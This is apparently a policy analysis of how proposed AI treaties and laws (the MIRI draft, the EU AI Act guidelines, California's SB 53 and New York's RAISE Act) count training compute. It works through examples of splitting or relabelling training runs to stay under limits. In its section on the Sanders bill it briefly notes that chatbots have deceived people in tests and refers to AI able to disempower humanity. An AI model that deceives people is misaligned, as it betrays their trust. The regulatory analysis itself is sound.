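The draft and its commentary also differ on which models the post-training limit covers. According to the commentary, the limit is "meant to apply to the post-training of AIs created prior to the agreement". But the definition covers every training run that follows a model's pretraining, and mentions older models only as an example. So if a company pretrained a new model with 3 × 10^23 FLOP and fine-tuned it with 2 × 10^23, the fine-tuning would break the rule as written, even though the total is half of what the company could have used for pretraining alone.

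The limit for pretraining is ten times higher than the limit for later training, which gives developers a reason to call as much of their training as possible "pretraining". The draft says pretraining comes before "any task- or domain-specific adaptation". Many developers put more computer code, mathematics or worked answers into the last part of pretraining, and it isn't clear whether this counts as adaptation. A single limit for the whole model would remove the need to decide.

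All of these problems can be fixed. Scher and colleagues call their text an illustration, treat its numbers as guesses and leave much of the detail to annexes that negotiators would have to write. A few sentences would probably be enough to say that all training of one model counts towards one total. Negotiators would then have to agree on when two models count as the same model, which is harder.

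### Approval, exceptions and changes to the limits

The draft exists in two versions, one in the 2025 paper and one on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The definitions in the website version's Article II are nearly the same as the paper's, and so are the limits. The main differences are in whose approval is required.

For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the paper requires written approval from both American and Chinese on-site inspectors. Under Article IV of *If Anyone Builds It*, the developer's government reports the run to an international agency, and the run is approved if the agency doesn't answer within 30 days. The agency can extend the deadline any number of times, but governments can appeal excessive delays.

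The paper also adds a whitelist of AI techniques, and a run above 10^22 FLOP may use only methods on that list. A new kind of training could therefore be illegal at a size where an older kind is legal. The online article has no such list, and it keeps information about declared runs confidential unless the agency finds a violation. In the paper, the international body passes this information to the United States and China so that each can check for itself. The paper's version would be slower and more intrusive, but it leaves less room for later disputes about whether a run had permission.

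Both versions allow exceptions above 10^24 FLOP, with oversight, for uses such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and for other activities that the head of the international body considers safe. In the online version, an exception needs a two-thirds vote of the executive council. In the paper, the technical body can grant an exception by itself, but any council member can veto it.

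These exceptions resemble the one for peaceful nuclear explosions that China wanted in the test ban, and they raise the same doubt about what else might be learned from the work. A developer who trains a large medical model on enough text about biology and chemistry may produce a model that is also good at other things. The international body could at least ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if its abilities looked worrying, whereas foreign observers could not have paused a nuclear explosion.

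Under the paper's Article III, the director-general of the technical body can change a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the executive council approves it. The council initially consists of the United States and China and decides by consensus, so either country can block approval.

A fast procedure makes sense when the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling, but it can make a lawful run unlawful partway through. If the director-general lowered the limit from 10^24 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP, a government would apparently have to halt an approved run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP already under way, because the draft requires governments to stop any run they find above the thresholds. The company could resume the run only with the technical body's approval.

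### The test-ban precedent for a number

Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 treaty's limit of 150 kilotons as a precedent for their own limits, and mention the 1963 treaty in a footnote. They do not cite the CTBT as a precedent for Article IV. They point out that treaties often set numerical limits, and argue that a number makes it harder for governments to dispute what a rule means.

A numerical limit does prevent some disputes. Nobody could claim that a 300-ton explosion was too small to count under a treaty that said "no more than ten tons". But a number mostly moves the dispute from the meaning of the word to the measurement. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of testing above 150 kilotons. That limit was clear, but American scientists disagreed among themselves about how to convert seismic magnitudes from the Soviet test site into yields.

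Operations are easier to calculate than yields if an inspector can see the code, the data and the chips, but that is a big condition. The method of counting operations is also unfinished. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that FLOP accounting still has technical ambiguities and needs more precise definitions.

### Why the drafters count operations

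The drafters would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but developers learn a model's abilities only after training it, and MIRI fears that by then it may be too late to contain a dangerous one. A developer can estimate the number of operations before a run begins, so everyone can know in advance which runs a limit on FLOP forbids. In this respect the limit would work better than the small yield limits that the nuclear powers discussed, because weapons scientists sometimes got much larger yields than they expected.

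Computing also costs money and requires chips, which outsiders can monitor. MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP would cost around a million dollars, so nobody would do it by accident. Sixteen H100s, the most that the draft lets anyone keep outside monitored facilities, would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, 73 days to reach the post-training limit, and two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Modifying an old model illegally would therefore be much easier than training a new one.

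Al Ramiah and colleagues consider the main alternative, testing models for dangerous abilities and pausing when one fails. They reject it as a trigger because testers can look only for dangers they have thought of. They also consider measuring how fast chips move data to and from memory, or to one another. Both speeds affect how large a model a cluster can train in practice, but they vary too much between systems to make a simple rule. They also favour FLOP because some laws already use compute thresholds, which negotiators could build on.

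The limit's weakness is that nobody knows how many operations it takes to train a dangerous model. Researchers can predict fairly well how a model's errors in predicting text will fall as it is pretrained on more data with more computing. MIRI points out that these predictions assume fixed algorithms and data, both of which are improving quickly, and that a lower error rate does not translate directly into an ability such as doing AI research. The drafters acknowledge that they are gambling that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement begins. They also say that the effects of post-training and of extra computing at inference are much less certain than those of pretraining.

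FLOP is therefore a good measure of a training run's size but only a rough measure of its danger. A ban based on FLOP can still work if its supporters want certainty about who has broken it, but they would have to accept that it forbids some harmless runs and might allow a dangerous one just under the limit.

### Limits a thousand times higher

The other proposals show how wide the uncertainty is. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, both *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre prohibit training only above 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the MIRI limit, and require licences from 10^25. MIRI would have banned the run that produced DeepSeek-R1, which used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, while the other two proposals would not have required a licence for it because of its size. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, an ability that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today would take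 10^24 in a little over six years.

Both proposals also limit a computing cluster's speed, which works even if nobody knows what the cluster is running. Aguirre's ceiling of 10^20 FLOP a second equals about 100,000 H100s at full speed. A cluster at that ceiling would need 116 days to reach 10^27 FLOP. At the limit in *A Narrow Path*, which is a tenth of Aguirre's, it would take more than three years. The speed limit therefore gives inspectors time to notice a forbidden run, but it also restricts a company that needs a very large cluster only to serve its customers.

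Unlike the MIRI draft, *A Narrow Path* sets no FLOP threshold for post-training. It would require a licence for modifications that increase a model's capability, including small, clever ones that the MIRI draft allows. But a developer may not know whether a change increases capability until after making it. Almost any useful fine-tuning also improves a model at something, so the developer and the regulator would have to agree on which improvements count.

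Koopmanschap and Barten list 10^25 FLOP as their strict limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues, in an earlier paper that Koopmanschap co-wrote, leave the number unsettled. In their chapter on thresholds, they mention 10^25 only as a figure that regulatory proposals often cite, and say that crossing it would trigger closer scrutiny. They put more emphasis on how to revise a limit than on where to start.

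It suggests that an expert panel should regularly lower the threshold, guided by a broad set of ability tests. For instance, if performance that once took 10^25 FLOP later took a quarter of that, the panel could cut the threshold to match. Al Ramiah and colleagues also want a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise. Using the tests this way is sensible, even though they are too unreliable to decide whether a single model is safe, but the panel's choice of tests would reopen disputes over capability.

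### Bans on what a model can do

The 2023 letter asked for a "public and verifiable" pause of at least six months on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted it in a draft bill on data centres. The letter did not define "more powerful". OpenAI had not published the size of GPT-4 or how much computing was used to train it, so other companies could not have used either as a standard for comparison. A company could also have trained a model that was better at programming and worse at everything else, and reasonably claimed to be complying.

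This was good enough for an appeal to public opinion, because readers knew roughly which projects the letter meant. The leading laboratories did not pause, so nobody had to decide whether a borderline project was covered.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act needs more precision because it proposes prison sentences. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office announced it as "forthcoming legislation" on 3 September 2026, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. A summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. It defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covered any system able to plan and carry out the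 disempowerment of humanity. The summary separately called for a pause on "advanced AI development", without defining that term or specifying an amount of computing.

When the sponsors introduced the bill on 23 September, both parts had changed. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes a definition that covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, also reported for the Associated Press that the bill refers to exceeding human ability. This narrows the ban, because a system that only equals people no longer falls under it. The definition still doesn't specify whether the system has to beat an average adult or the best specialist in each field, or how to count domains.

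The second test, about destroying or disempowering humanity, is close to MIRI's definition of superintelligence. That definition is workable for MIRI because, in practice, its limits on FLOP determine which training runs are prohibited. Under the bill's permanent ban, a prosecutor might have to prove that a system could overpower humanity, and no safe experiment could show that.

The bill is also meant to catch dangerous systems earlier. Roll Call reported that it bans AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans, modify its own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign to watch for. The difference between a ban and a warning sign matters because ordinary chatbots have deceived people in tests, so a ban based on deception alone might cover systems that companies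 already sell.

The sponsors have now set a numerical threshold for the pause. According to Stan, the bill's section-by-section summary defines advanced AI systems as those trained with 10^25 operations or more. The pause would start at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. Because the pause would start immediately, companies would need to know on the first day whether they had to stop, and they could not learn that from a capability test the department had yet to write.

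Cappelletti wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Congress under Republican control. If it does not pass before that Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, and they could then clarify the pause. The MIRI draft's limit applies to a training run, whereas the bill's figure describes a system by the training it has already had. A company with a model above 10^25 operations might retrain it for an afternoon to fix a security flaw, using less than a millionth of that amount. The system is clearly advanced under the bill's definition, but whether the retraining is "advanced AI development" depends on what the law means by "development".

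## When does further training of an existing model become a new run?

During training, developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters and usually of the training algorithm's working figures. Training can therefore resume from a checkpoint a minute or a year later, on other chips and under another owner, almost as if it had never stopped. Large runs stop often. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions, most of them unplanned, during 54 days of training the largest Llama 3 model. If every restart counted as a new run, developers could largely avoid a limit on the size of a run by stopping and restarting.

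A ban therefore needs a rule for which stretches of training count as one run. Negotiators could use time, as the protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty does when it adds up the yields of explosions within a tenth of a second. But a stored model doesn't degrade, so a developer could wait out whatever gap the treaty named. Negotiators could instead start a new count when the data changes, but developers also change their data during ordinary pretraining. If the treaty treated all the training a developer planned together as one run, inspectors would have to prove what the developer had planned.

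The remaining option is to count FLOP by descent. Each stage of training starts from some set of parameters, and a rule could add the total FLOP used to produce those parameters to the new model's total. This rule doesn't depend on dates, labels or intentions. However, it requires somebody to know the earlier total, and it makes a developer who trains another developer's model further answerable for the computing the other did.

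### Ten stages, each under the limit

The difference shows up in an example using the MIRI draft's limits, 10^24 FLOP for training and 10^23 for post-training. A company pretrains a model with 20 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens, which takes 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP. It then trains the model further in ten stages of 0.8 trillion tokens. Each stage takes

6 × (20 × 10^9) × (0.8 × 10^12) = 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP.

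The pretraining and each of the ten stages are 4 percent below their limits, but together they total 1.92 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly twice what the draft allows for training.

If officials count each stage separately, the company has complied and can keep adding stages. After a hundred stages, training the model would have used 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP, more than ten times the limit.

If officials count all training over the model's life, the total crosses 10^24 during the first stage, after about 333 billion of the 800 billion tokens. They could instead count only the post-training and compare that total with 10^23. The first stage would then be legal, and the violation would come 33 billion tokens into the second.

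Suppose instead that the count restarts when a new developer takes over. A second company that buys the pretrained model and carries out all ten stages has used only 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the training limit. It would stay under the post-training limit only if officials still counted each stage separately. Ten companies that did one stage each would be under both limits even if officials added up each company's work. The final parameters could be identical in all these cases.

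Even if officials counted each stage as a separate run, the ten stages would be hard to hide under the draft by Scher and colleagues. The draft requires approval for runs above 10^22 FLOP, and an official might question repeated requests for the same model. The company could avoid these requests by splitting the work into a hundred stages of 80 billion tokens, each using 9.6 × 10^21 FLOP, just below the threshold.

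Developers can also split the work in parallel. Ten companies could each train a copy of the pretrained model on a different 0.8 trillion tokens, then merge the copies by averaging their parameters. The merged model is usually not as good as one model trained on all the data, though it can be useful. No copy has used more than 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP, including pretraining. The merged model's total is 1.92 × 10^24 FLOP if the shared pretraining is counted once, and 1.06 × 10^25 if it is counted again for every copy. The smaller figure is the amount of computing actually done, so a rule of descent should count a shared ancestor only once.

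### The European one-third rule

Governments have already had to write rules for counting training compute in laws that impose duties on AI developers. A developer who exceeds a compute threshold has to file documents or assess risks, but these laws don't forbid any training run. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its provider must test it, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

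The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, explain how the Commission counts further training. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

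For the company that made the model, the guidelines in effect add up compute over the model's lifetime, which begins with its large pretraining run. Anything the company does to the model later, before or after release, "forms part of the same model's lifecycle rather than giving rise to new models". In its summary, *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick takes this to mean that later training by the original provider never produces a new model. The company in the example would cross a limit of 10^24 FLOP in the first stage.

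A company that released its model and then carried out the ten stages might still argue that they don't count toward the total, because one of the Act's recitals (explanatory notes at the front of the law) refers to work meant to improve the model "prior to deployment". Under the guidelines, however, providers are supposed to track the total over the model's whole life. The company's argument is also fairly weak because the recital lists what the total "includes", and that list need not be complete.

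The guidelines set a much looser rule for other developers. A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes "greater than a third of the training compute of the original model", and its duties are then mostly limited to the modification. In the example, that threshold is 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, and each stage uses a tenth of the original compute. The guidelines contain no rule for adding up successive modifications. A second company that ran all ten stages would become a provider during the fourth if the stages count as one modification, but would never become one if they count as ten.

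The European Commission chose a fraction because training a larger model on the same data takes more computing, so a fixed number, like MIRI's, would be stricter for large models. Under the European rule, a company could add up to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP to a model of DeepSeek-R1's size before becoming its provider. That is 13 times MIRI's limit for post-training.

If the second company doesn't know how much computing the original model took and can't estimate it, the guidelines use the relevant legal threshold instead, which is 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 10^23 for other general-purpose models. The model in the example is in the second group, so the line would drop from 3.2 × 10^23 to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. A single stage would then make the company a provider, though it would be only a minor change if the company knew the original figure.

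The one-third rule can also leave a gap. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24. The total is above 10^25, where the law presumes systemic risk. By the numbers alone, however, neither company has the extra duties, because the first did not do the additional training and the second used only 22 percent of the original amount. The Commission could still act, because it calls the one-third figure "indicative" and asks whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under a ban, this approach would have officials arguing about capabilities again, which the compute threshold was meant to prevent.

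The guidelines also accept estimates with an error of up to 30 percent, so a reported 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP might be 1.25 × 10^24. This allowance is reasonable when the consequence is more paperwork, but a ban with a limit of 10^24 FLOP would need either better measurements or a wide safety margin.

The rule has probably not changed since 2025. In May 2026, the official download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still offered only the July 2025 text. A law firm's update, Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), dates guidelines on these models to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another. But it reports the same threshold of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models and no new rule on modifications, so the dates may be mistakes. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory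 threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update to the higher threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but that the Commission had not committed to one. Dozens of models were about to pass that threshold.

### California and New York

California's 2025 law SB 53 counts the computation used to train a model over its lifetime. The law covers "frontier models", those trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the archived text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the total includes "the original training run" and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications the developer applies" to an earlier model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* also interprets the total as cumulative.

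With a threshold of 10^24 instead of 10^26, the company in the example would cross it in the first stage if it did all the work itself. The company could object that the ten stages are continued pretraining, which the list doesn't mention, so they would have to count as "other material modifications". A stage that adds a tenth to the model's training is surely material, but a company that split the work into thousands of pieces might argue that no single piece was material.

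The law is harder to apply when a different company does the further training. Its duties fall on a "frontier developer", defined as someone who trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to meet the threshold. In the example, the two companies used 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP each. The model's total exceeds the threshold, but neither company used enough by itself to be a frontier developer. A court might avoid this result by counting the original run toward the second company's total, because the threshold's definition includes that run. However, the words "the person has used" suggest that only a company's own computing counts. The law combines the revenues of companies under common control to determine who is a large developer, but it has no similar rule for their computing.

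New York copied California's counting rule when it amended its RAISE Act. The act originally covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of over $100 million, as well as models distilled from them, meaning trained on their outputs. The final amendment dropped the cost test and the rule on distilled models, and took its definition from California almost word for word, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

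New York handles one kind of splitting better than SB 53. The amending bill, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". If the companies in the example had agreed to divide the training among themselves, New York could treat them as one developer and add up their work. SB 53's definitions contain nothing similar. New York also requires a large developer to file a new disclosure statement when a frontier model changes owners, so the state would at least learn of the handover.

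The table shows when each rule would first catch the ten-stage example, with 10^24 FLOP in place of the thresholds in the actual laws.

| Counting rule | One company does everything | A second company does all ten stages | Ten new companies do one stage each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each run separately | never | never | never |
| All training of the model | first stage | first stage | first stage |
| Each company's own training | first stage | never | never |
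| EU guidelines | first stage | fourth stage if the stages add up, otherwise never | never |
| California's SB 53 | first stage | first stage for the model, but perhaps no responsible developer | same |
| New York's RAISE Act | first stage | as in California, but companies acting in concert count as one | same |

Before SB 53, California's legislature passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, in 2024. The bill came closer to controlling the act of training than the later laws do. It would have required developers to put a shutdown capability and a safety protocol in place "before beginning to initially train a covered model". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying that it overreached and applied strict standards to basic AI functions, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*.

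The final version of SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. A fine-tuned version counted as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The operations threshold for fine-tuning was 30 percent of the main one, close to the later European fraction, though SB 1047 set it as a fixed number. The fine-tuning rule applied only if the original model was already covered. In the example, the original model is just under the limit, so even a single huge stage of further training would not have triggered the rule. The bill would have applied to the company only if a court had read "trained" to include all training since the model's first day.

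### How much capability the later training adds

Splitting a run is worth the trouble only if the extra training makes the model better. If the ten stages use more of the same general text, they may not add much. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and fitted a formula for a model's average error in predicting text:

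error ≈ 1.69 + 406.4 / parameters^0.34 + 410.7 / tokens^0.28.

For a model with 20 billion parameters, the formula gives an error of 1.918 after 8 trillion tokens and 1.900 after 16 trillion, a drop of less than 1 percent. No amount of training removes 1.69 of that error, and the rest falls by only about 8 percent. These figures are rough because the DeepMind models trained on far fewer tokens for their size. A small drop in error can also come with a larger gain on some tasks.

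More pretraining can make later fine-tuning less effective. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer et al., 2025) compared two versions of the same one-billion-parameter model, pretrained on 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. After identical fine-tuning to follow instructions, the 3-trillion-token version did over 2 percent worse on several standard tests. The model was small, so this result may not hold for models near the limit.

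A little further training on carefully chosen data can greatly improve a model at some tasks. Lewkowycz and colleagues at Google continued training PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) reports that the new model solved 33.6 percent of a set of competition mathematics problems, up from 8.8 percent. The extra training used 26 billion tokens, against 780 billion for the original. By the usual formula it took about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, so it would have fitted under MIRI's post-training limit. The gain was much smaller on word problems for schoolchildren, where the score rose from 56.5 to 58.8 percent.

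A more recent experiment used far less computing. For *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba on 1,000 questions, with worked reasoning generated by a Google model. This took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. The model's score on a 30-question mathematics contest rose from 26.7 to 50 percent, and to 56.7 percent when the researchers forced it to keep reasoning longer. Its score on a set of hard science questions rose from 49 to 59.6 percent.

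Those chips could have performed at most 2.5 × 10^19 operations in the 26 minutes. That is less than 1/100,000 of the operations used to pretrain the model, and 1/400 of the amount above which the MIRI draft requires approval. The draft would also let anyone keep that many chips unmonitored, so nobody would have needed to split this run to avoid attention.

The *s1* model had already learned a great deal of mathematics, and the new examples mostly taught it to reason at length before answering, so the result doesn't mean that 26 minutes of training can replace months of pretraining. The test was also small, with only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Still, the four experiments suggest that the amount of computing is a poor guide to what later training achieves, and that the choice of data and the model's existing knowledge matter more. *Training Compute Thresholds*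 (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, likewise reports that the link between pretraining compute and capability has weakened as developers do more after pretraining.

Adding up the compute from all stages therefore protects the limit on pretraining, because nobody can build a 2 × 10^24 FLOP model through a series of smaller, legal runs. It does much less to keep existing models from improving. Preventing such improvement would require an additional rule about data, methods or capabilities.

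### What to do about small changes

A strict limit on a model's lifetime training compute would ban a lot of harmless work, because nobody could further train an existing model that had already used more than 10^24 FLOP. A bank might want to fine-tune such a model to sort its customers' letters. Training a 20-billion-parameter model on ten million tokens takes 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP, around a millionth of the pretraining compute in the example. A treaty that made this a violation while allowing a new run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP would be hard to defend.

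The simplest answer is to ignore runs below a minimum size. If the minimum were 10^20 FLOP, the bank could fine-tune its model without telling anyone, and a company trying to hide the ten-stage programme would have to split it into at least 9,600 runs. Software could do this automatically, so the rule also needs a cap on the combined size of the small runs. In the example, a cap of 1 percent of the original training would allow 80 billion tokens of further training, which is plenty for ordinary business use but too little to double the model's training. Small runs are not always harmless, though, and this cap would allow several hundred like *s1*.

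A ban could also exempt training for certain purposes, such as fixing security flaws. The computation is the same whatever the purpose, so an inspector would have to look at the data and perhaps test the model afterwards. The exemption that Britain and France wanted for warhead safety tests had the same weakness. An AI inspector could verify the purpose somewhat more easily than an observer of such a test, because the training data still exists and the inspector can rerun part of the job. But developers would have to open their files for every exempt run, and many would rather wait for a permit.

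A study published alongside that of Erben and colleagues proposes treating a modified model as new if its behaviour has changed enough. This rule would exempt the bank and would probably catch *s1*, but the test comes after the training, when it is too late to prevent a banned run.

Existing laws mostly handle this problem by making small changes easy to report or exempting them from reporting. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, developers who make minor changes to another company's model do not take on a provider's duties. California counts the compute used for every material modification towards a model's total, but requires a new public report only for a new model or a "substantially modified" one. Large developers describe in their published safety frameworks how they decide which modifications are substantial. Letting the regulated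 company decide is tolerable for a transparency report, but few governments would let a rival decide for itself under a treaty.

In the same way, a treaty could still count a model's training without requiring approval for every run. Erben and colleagues recommend counting by default all computing that directly contributes to a released model's parameters, apart from a list of exclusions. Developers could keep a running total for each model, report small runs together every few months, and ask for approval only before a large run or when the total came near the limit. Models already above the limit when the treaty began would need their own allowance for later training, as in the MIRI draft, but the allowance would apply to all later runs combined.

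The totals would be hardest to keep for models whose parameters anyone can download. Thousands of people may modify such a model, publish their versions and build on one another's, often without recording how much computing they used. A company that built on the sixth version might not know about the first five. The treaty could borrow the European idea of substituting a figure when the real one is unknown, and assume that a model without records has already used its whole allowance. Companies would then avoid undocumented versions, and people who wanted others to use their models would have a reason to publish the total computing used.

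## How should reinforcement learning and model-generated data be counted?

A developer who keeps a running total for each model still has to decide which computations to include. For pretraining this is fairly easy because the text already exists and nearly all the computing goes into adjusting the parameters. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own training material, and a second model may grade it. Generating and grading are inference, which the drafted bans mostly do not restrict, but the training requires them.

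### Inside a reinforcement learning run

An RL run repeats a short loop many times:

1. The developer gives the model a batch of tasks, such as mathematics problems or broken programs to repair.
2. The model writes several attempts at each task. This takes about 2 operations per parameter for every token it writes.
3. A program checks the answers, or another model reads the attempts and grades them.
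4. An algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. This takes about 6 operations per parameter for every token it uses.

The adjusted model then starts on the next batch. Only the fourth step changes any parameters.

Suppose a model with 20 billion parameters writes 0.8 trillion tokens of attempts, and the developer trains it on all of them. Writing takes

2 × (20 × 10^9) × (0.8 × 10^12) = 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP,

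and updating takes

6 × (20 × 10^9) × (0.8 × 10^12) = 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP.

The MIRI draft limits post-training to 10^23 FLOP, so whether this run is legal depends on what officials count.

| What officials count | Total FLOP | Against the limit of 10^23 |
|---|---|---|
| updates only | 9.6 × 10^22 | 4 percent under |
| updates and writing | 1.28 × 10^23 | 28 percent over |
| updates, writing, and grading by a model of the same size | 1.6 × 10^23 | 60 percent over |
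| updates, writing, and grading by a model with 400 billion parameters | 7.7 × 10^23 | 7.7 times the limit |

Grading takes almost no computing when a program can check the answer. A model that grades has to read every attempt, which takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, so a large grader can use more computing than the model it helps train. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026), which compares ways to divide a fixed RL compute budget, counts the computing used for grading. Model graders are common. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, describes modern post-training as many rounds in which a model writes new text and a reward model or a chatbot acting as judge scores it.

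In the example, writing takes a quarter of the computing if grading uses no computing. That share rises when developers discard attempts, which they often do. For example, if the model always or never solves a task, none of its attempts is better than the others, so there is nothing to reinforce. Suppose the developer has the model write 8 trillion tokens and trains it on the best tenth. Updating still takes 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP, but writing now takes 3.2 × 10^23, or 77 percent of the total. A rule that counts only updates would allow this run, even though the run's total computing is more than four times the limit.

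AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system from DeepMind, learned the board game Go by playing against itself and searching through many possible continuations before each move. Erben and colleagues estimate that producing one move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on it took about 10^11. Counting only the training updates would have missed more than 99 percent of the computing.

The MIRI draft probably counts the whole reinforcement learning loop, because the definition of a training run in If Anyone Builds It includes self-play, which consists mostly of playing. But a developer could argue that only the update step optimises the parameters and that the rest is ordinary inference. The treaty could settle this in one sentence.

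Erben and colleagues suggest counting a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it produces training material that depends on the model's current state. A model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning meet the second condition, because they show what the model gets right and wrong at that point in its training.

They would also let developers skip detailed tracking of activities that together use less than 20 percent of a model's total training compute. That is sensible for a law whose thresholds are a factor of ten apart, but it would not work for the MIRI limit. If the model in the example had used 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP in pretraining, writing the attempts would be about 3 percent of its total, and the run's legality would depend on whether that 3 percent was counted.

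Officials could estimate the total from the number of chips, how long they ran and how busy they were, which would count writing, grading and updating without having to sort them. However, chips do less useful work per hour in RL because they spend much of their time on inference. *R and D vs training compute*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, assumes that chips reach 5 to 20 percent of their top speed in RL, against 15 to 35 percent in pretraining. At 10 percent, a thousand H100s would need 15 days for the run of 1.28 × 10^23 FLOP. An official who saw 15 days of use and assumed 30 percent would report three times the true figure, so the developer would need to supply measurements of how busy the chips were.

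### How much of training is now reinforcement learning?

How to count reinforcement learning and model-generated data mattered little when post-training was small. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning the largest Llama 3 model on example answers in 2024 took about 1 percent as much compute as pretraining. For DeepSeek-R1, which generates long reasoning before answering, they cite an estimate that post-training took about 20 percent of the total compute. If that total was about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, post-training used about 8 × 10^23, eight times what the MIRI draft allows for it.

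At least one developer has since used more compute for RL than went into pretraining the base model. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Digital Applied, reports that the programming-tool company Cursor disclosed this about its model Composer 1.5, for which it scaled up RL 20-fold on the same base. The post concludes that post-training now outweighs pretraining at the leading laboratories in general, but a single specialised coding model is weak evidence for that.

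Other evidence suggests that RL's share of training compute is growing, but doesn't show how large it is. Kourabi and Patel wrote in *RL Environments and RL for Science* (January 2026) that the laboratories were "laser focused" on scaling compute for RL and that major gains were coming from it. Lambert said in November that complete post-training at the frontier was becoming too expensive for most researchers, as pretraining had by early 2023. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a formula for how pretraining and RL together affect a model's success at reasoning tasks. When extrapolated, the formula implies that RL's optimal share of the budget rises as the total budget grows.

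Pretraining is still improving, though. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports an estimate by the evaluation group METR that OpenAI's pretraining loss, or error in predicting text, has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. So RL's share might not keep rising.

Anthropic recently disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP. That total includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum note that cites a clarification on Twitter. The note doesn't separate the compute used for generating attempts from the compute used for updating parameters. California's SB 53 also has a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so the method of counting could decide whether the law applies to a model just under that figure. Anthropic's *Measurements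 for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how a lab allocates its compute, which would at least let outsiders see where such questions arise.

### What the extra reinforcement learning bought

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 and o3 scores 149 on an index that Anthropic builds from many capability tests. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to RL. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137. Radar Digital gives a similar series for Anthropic's models: Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic obtained the scores under different test settings, and models such as o3 also gain from reasoning longer before they answer.

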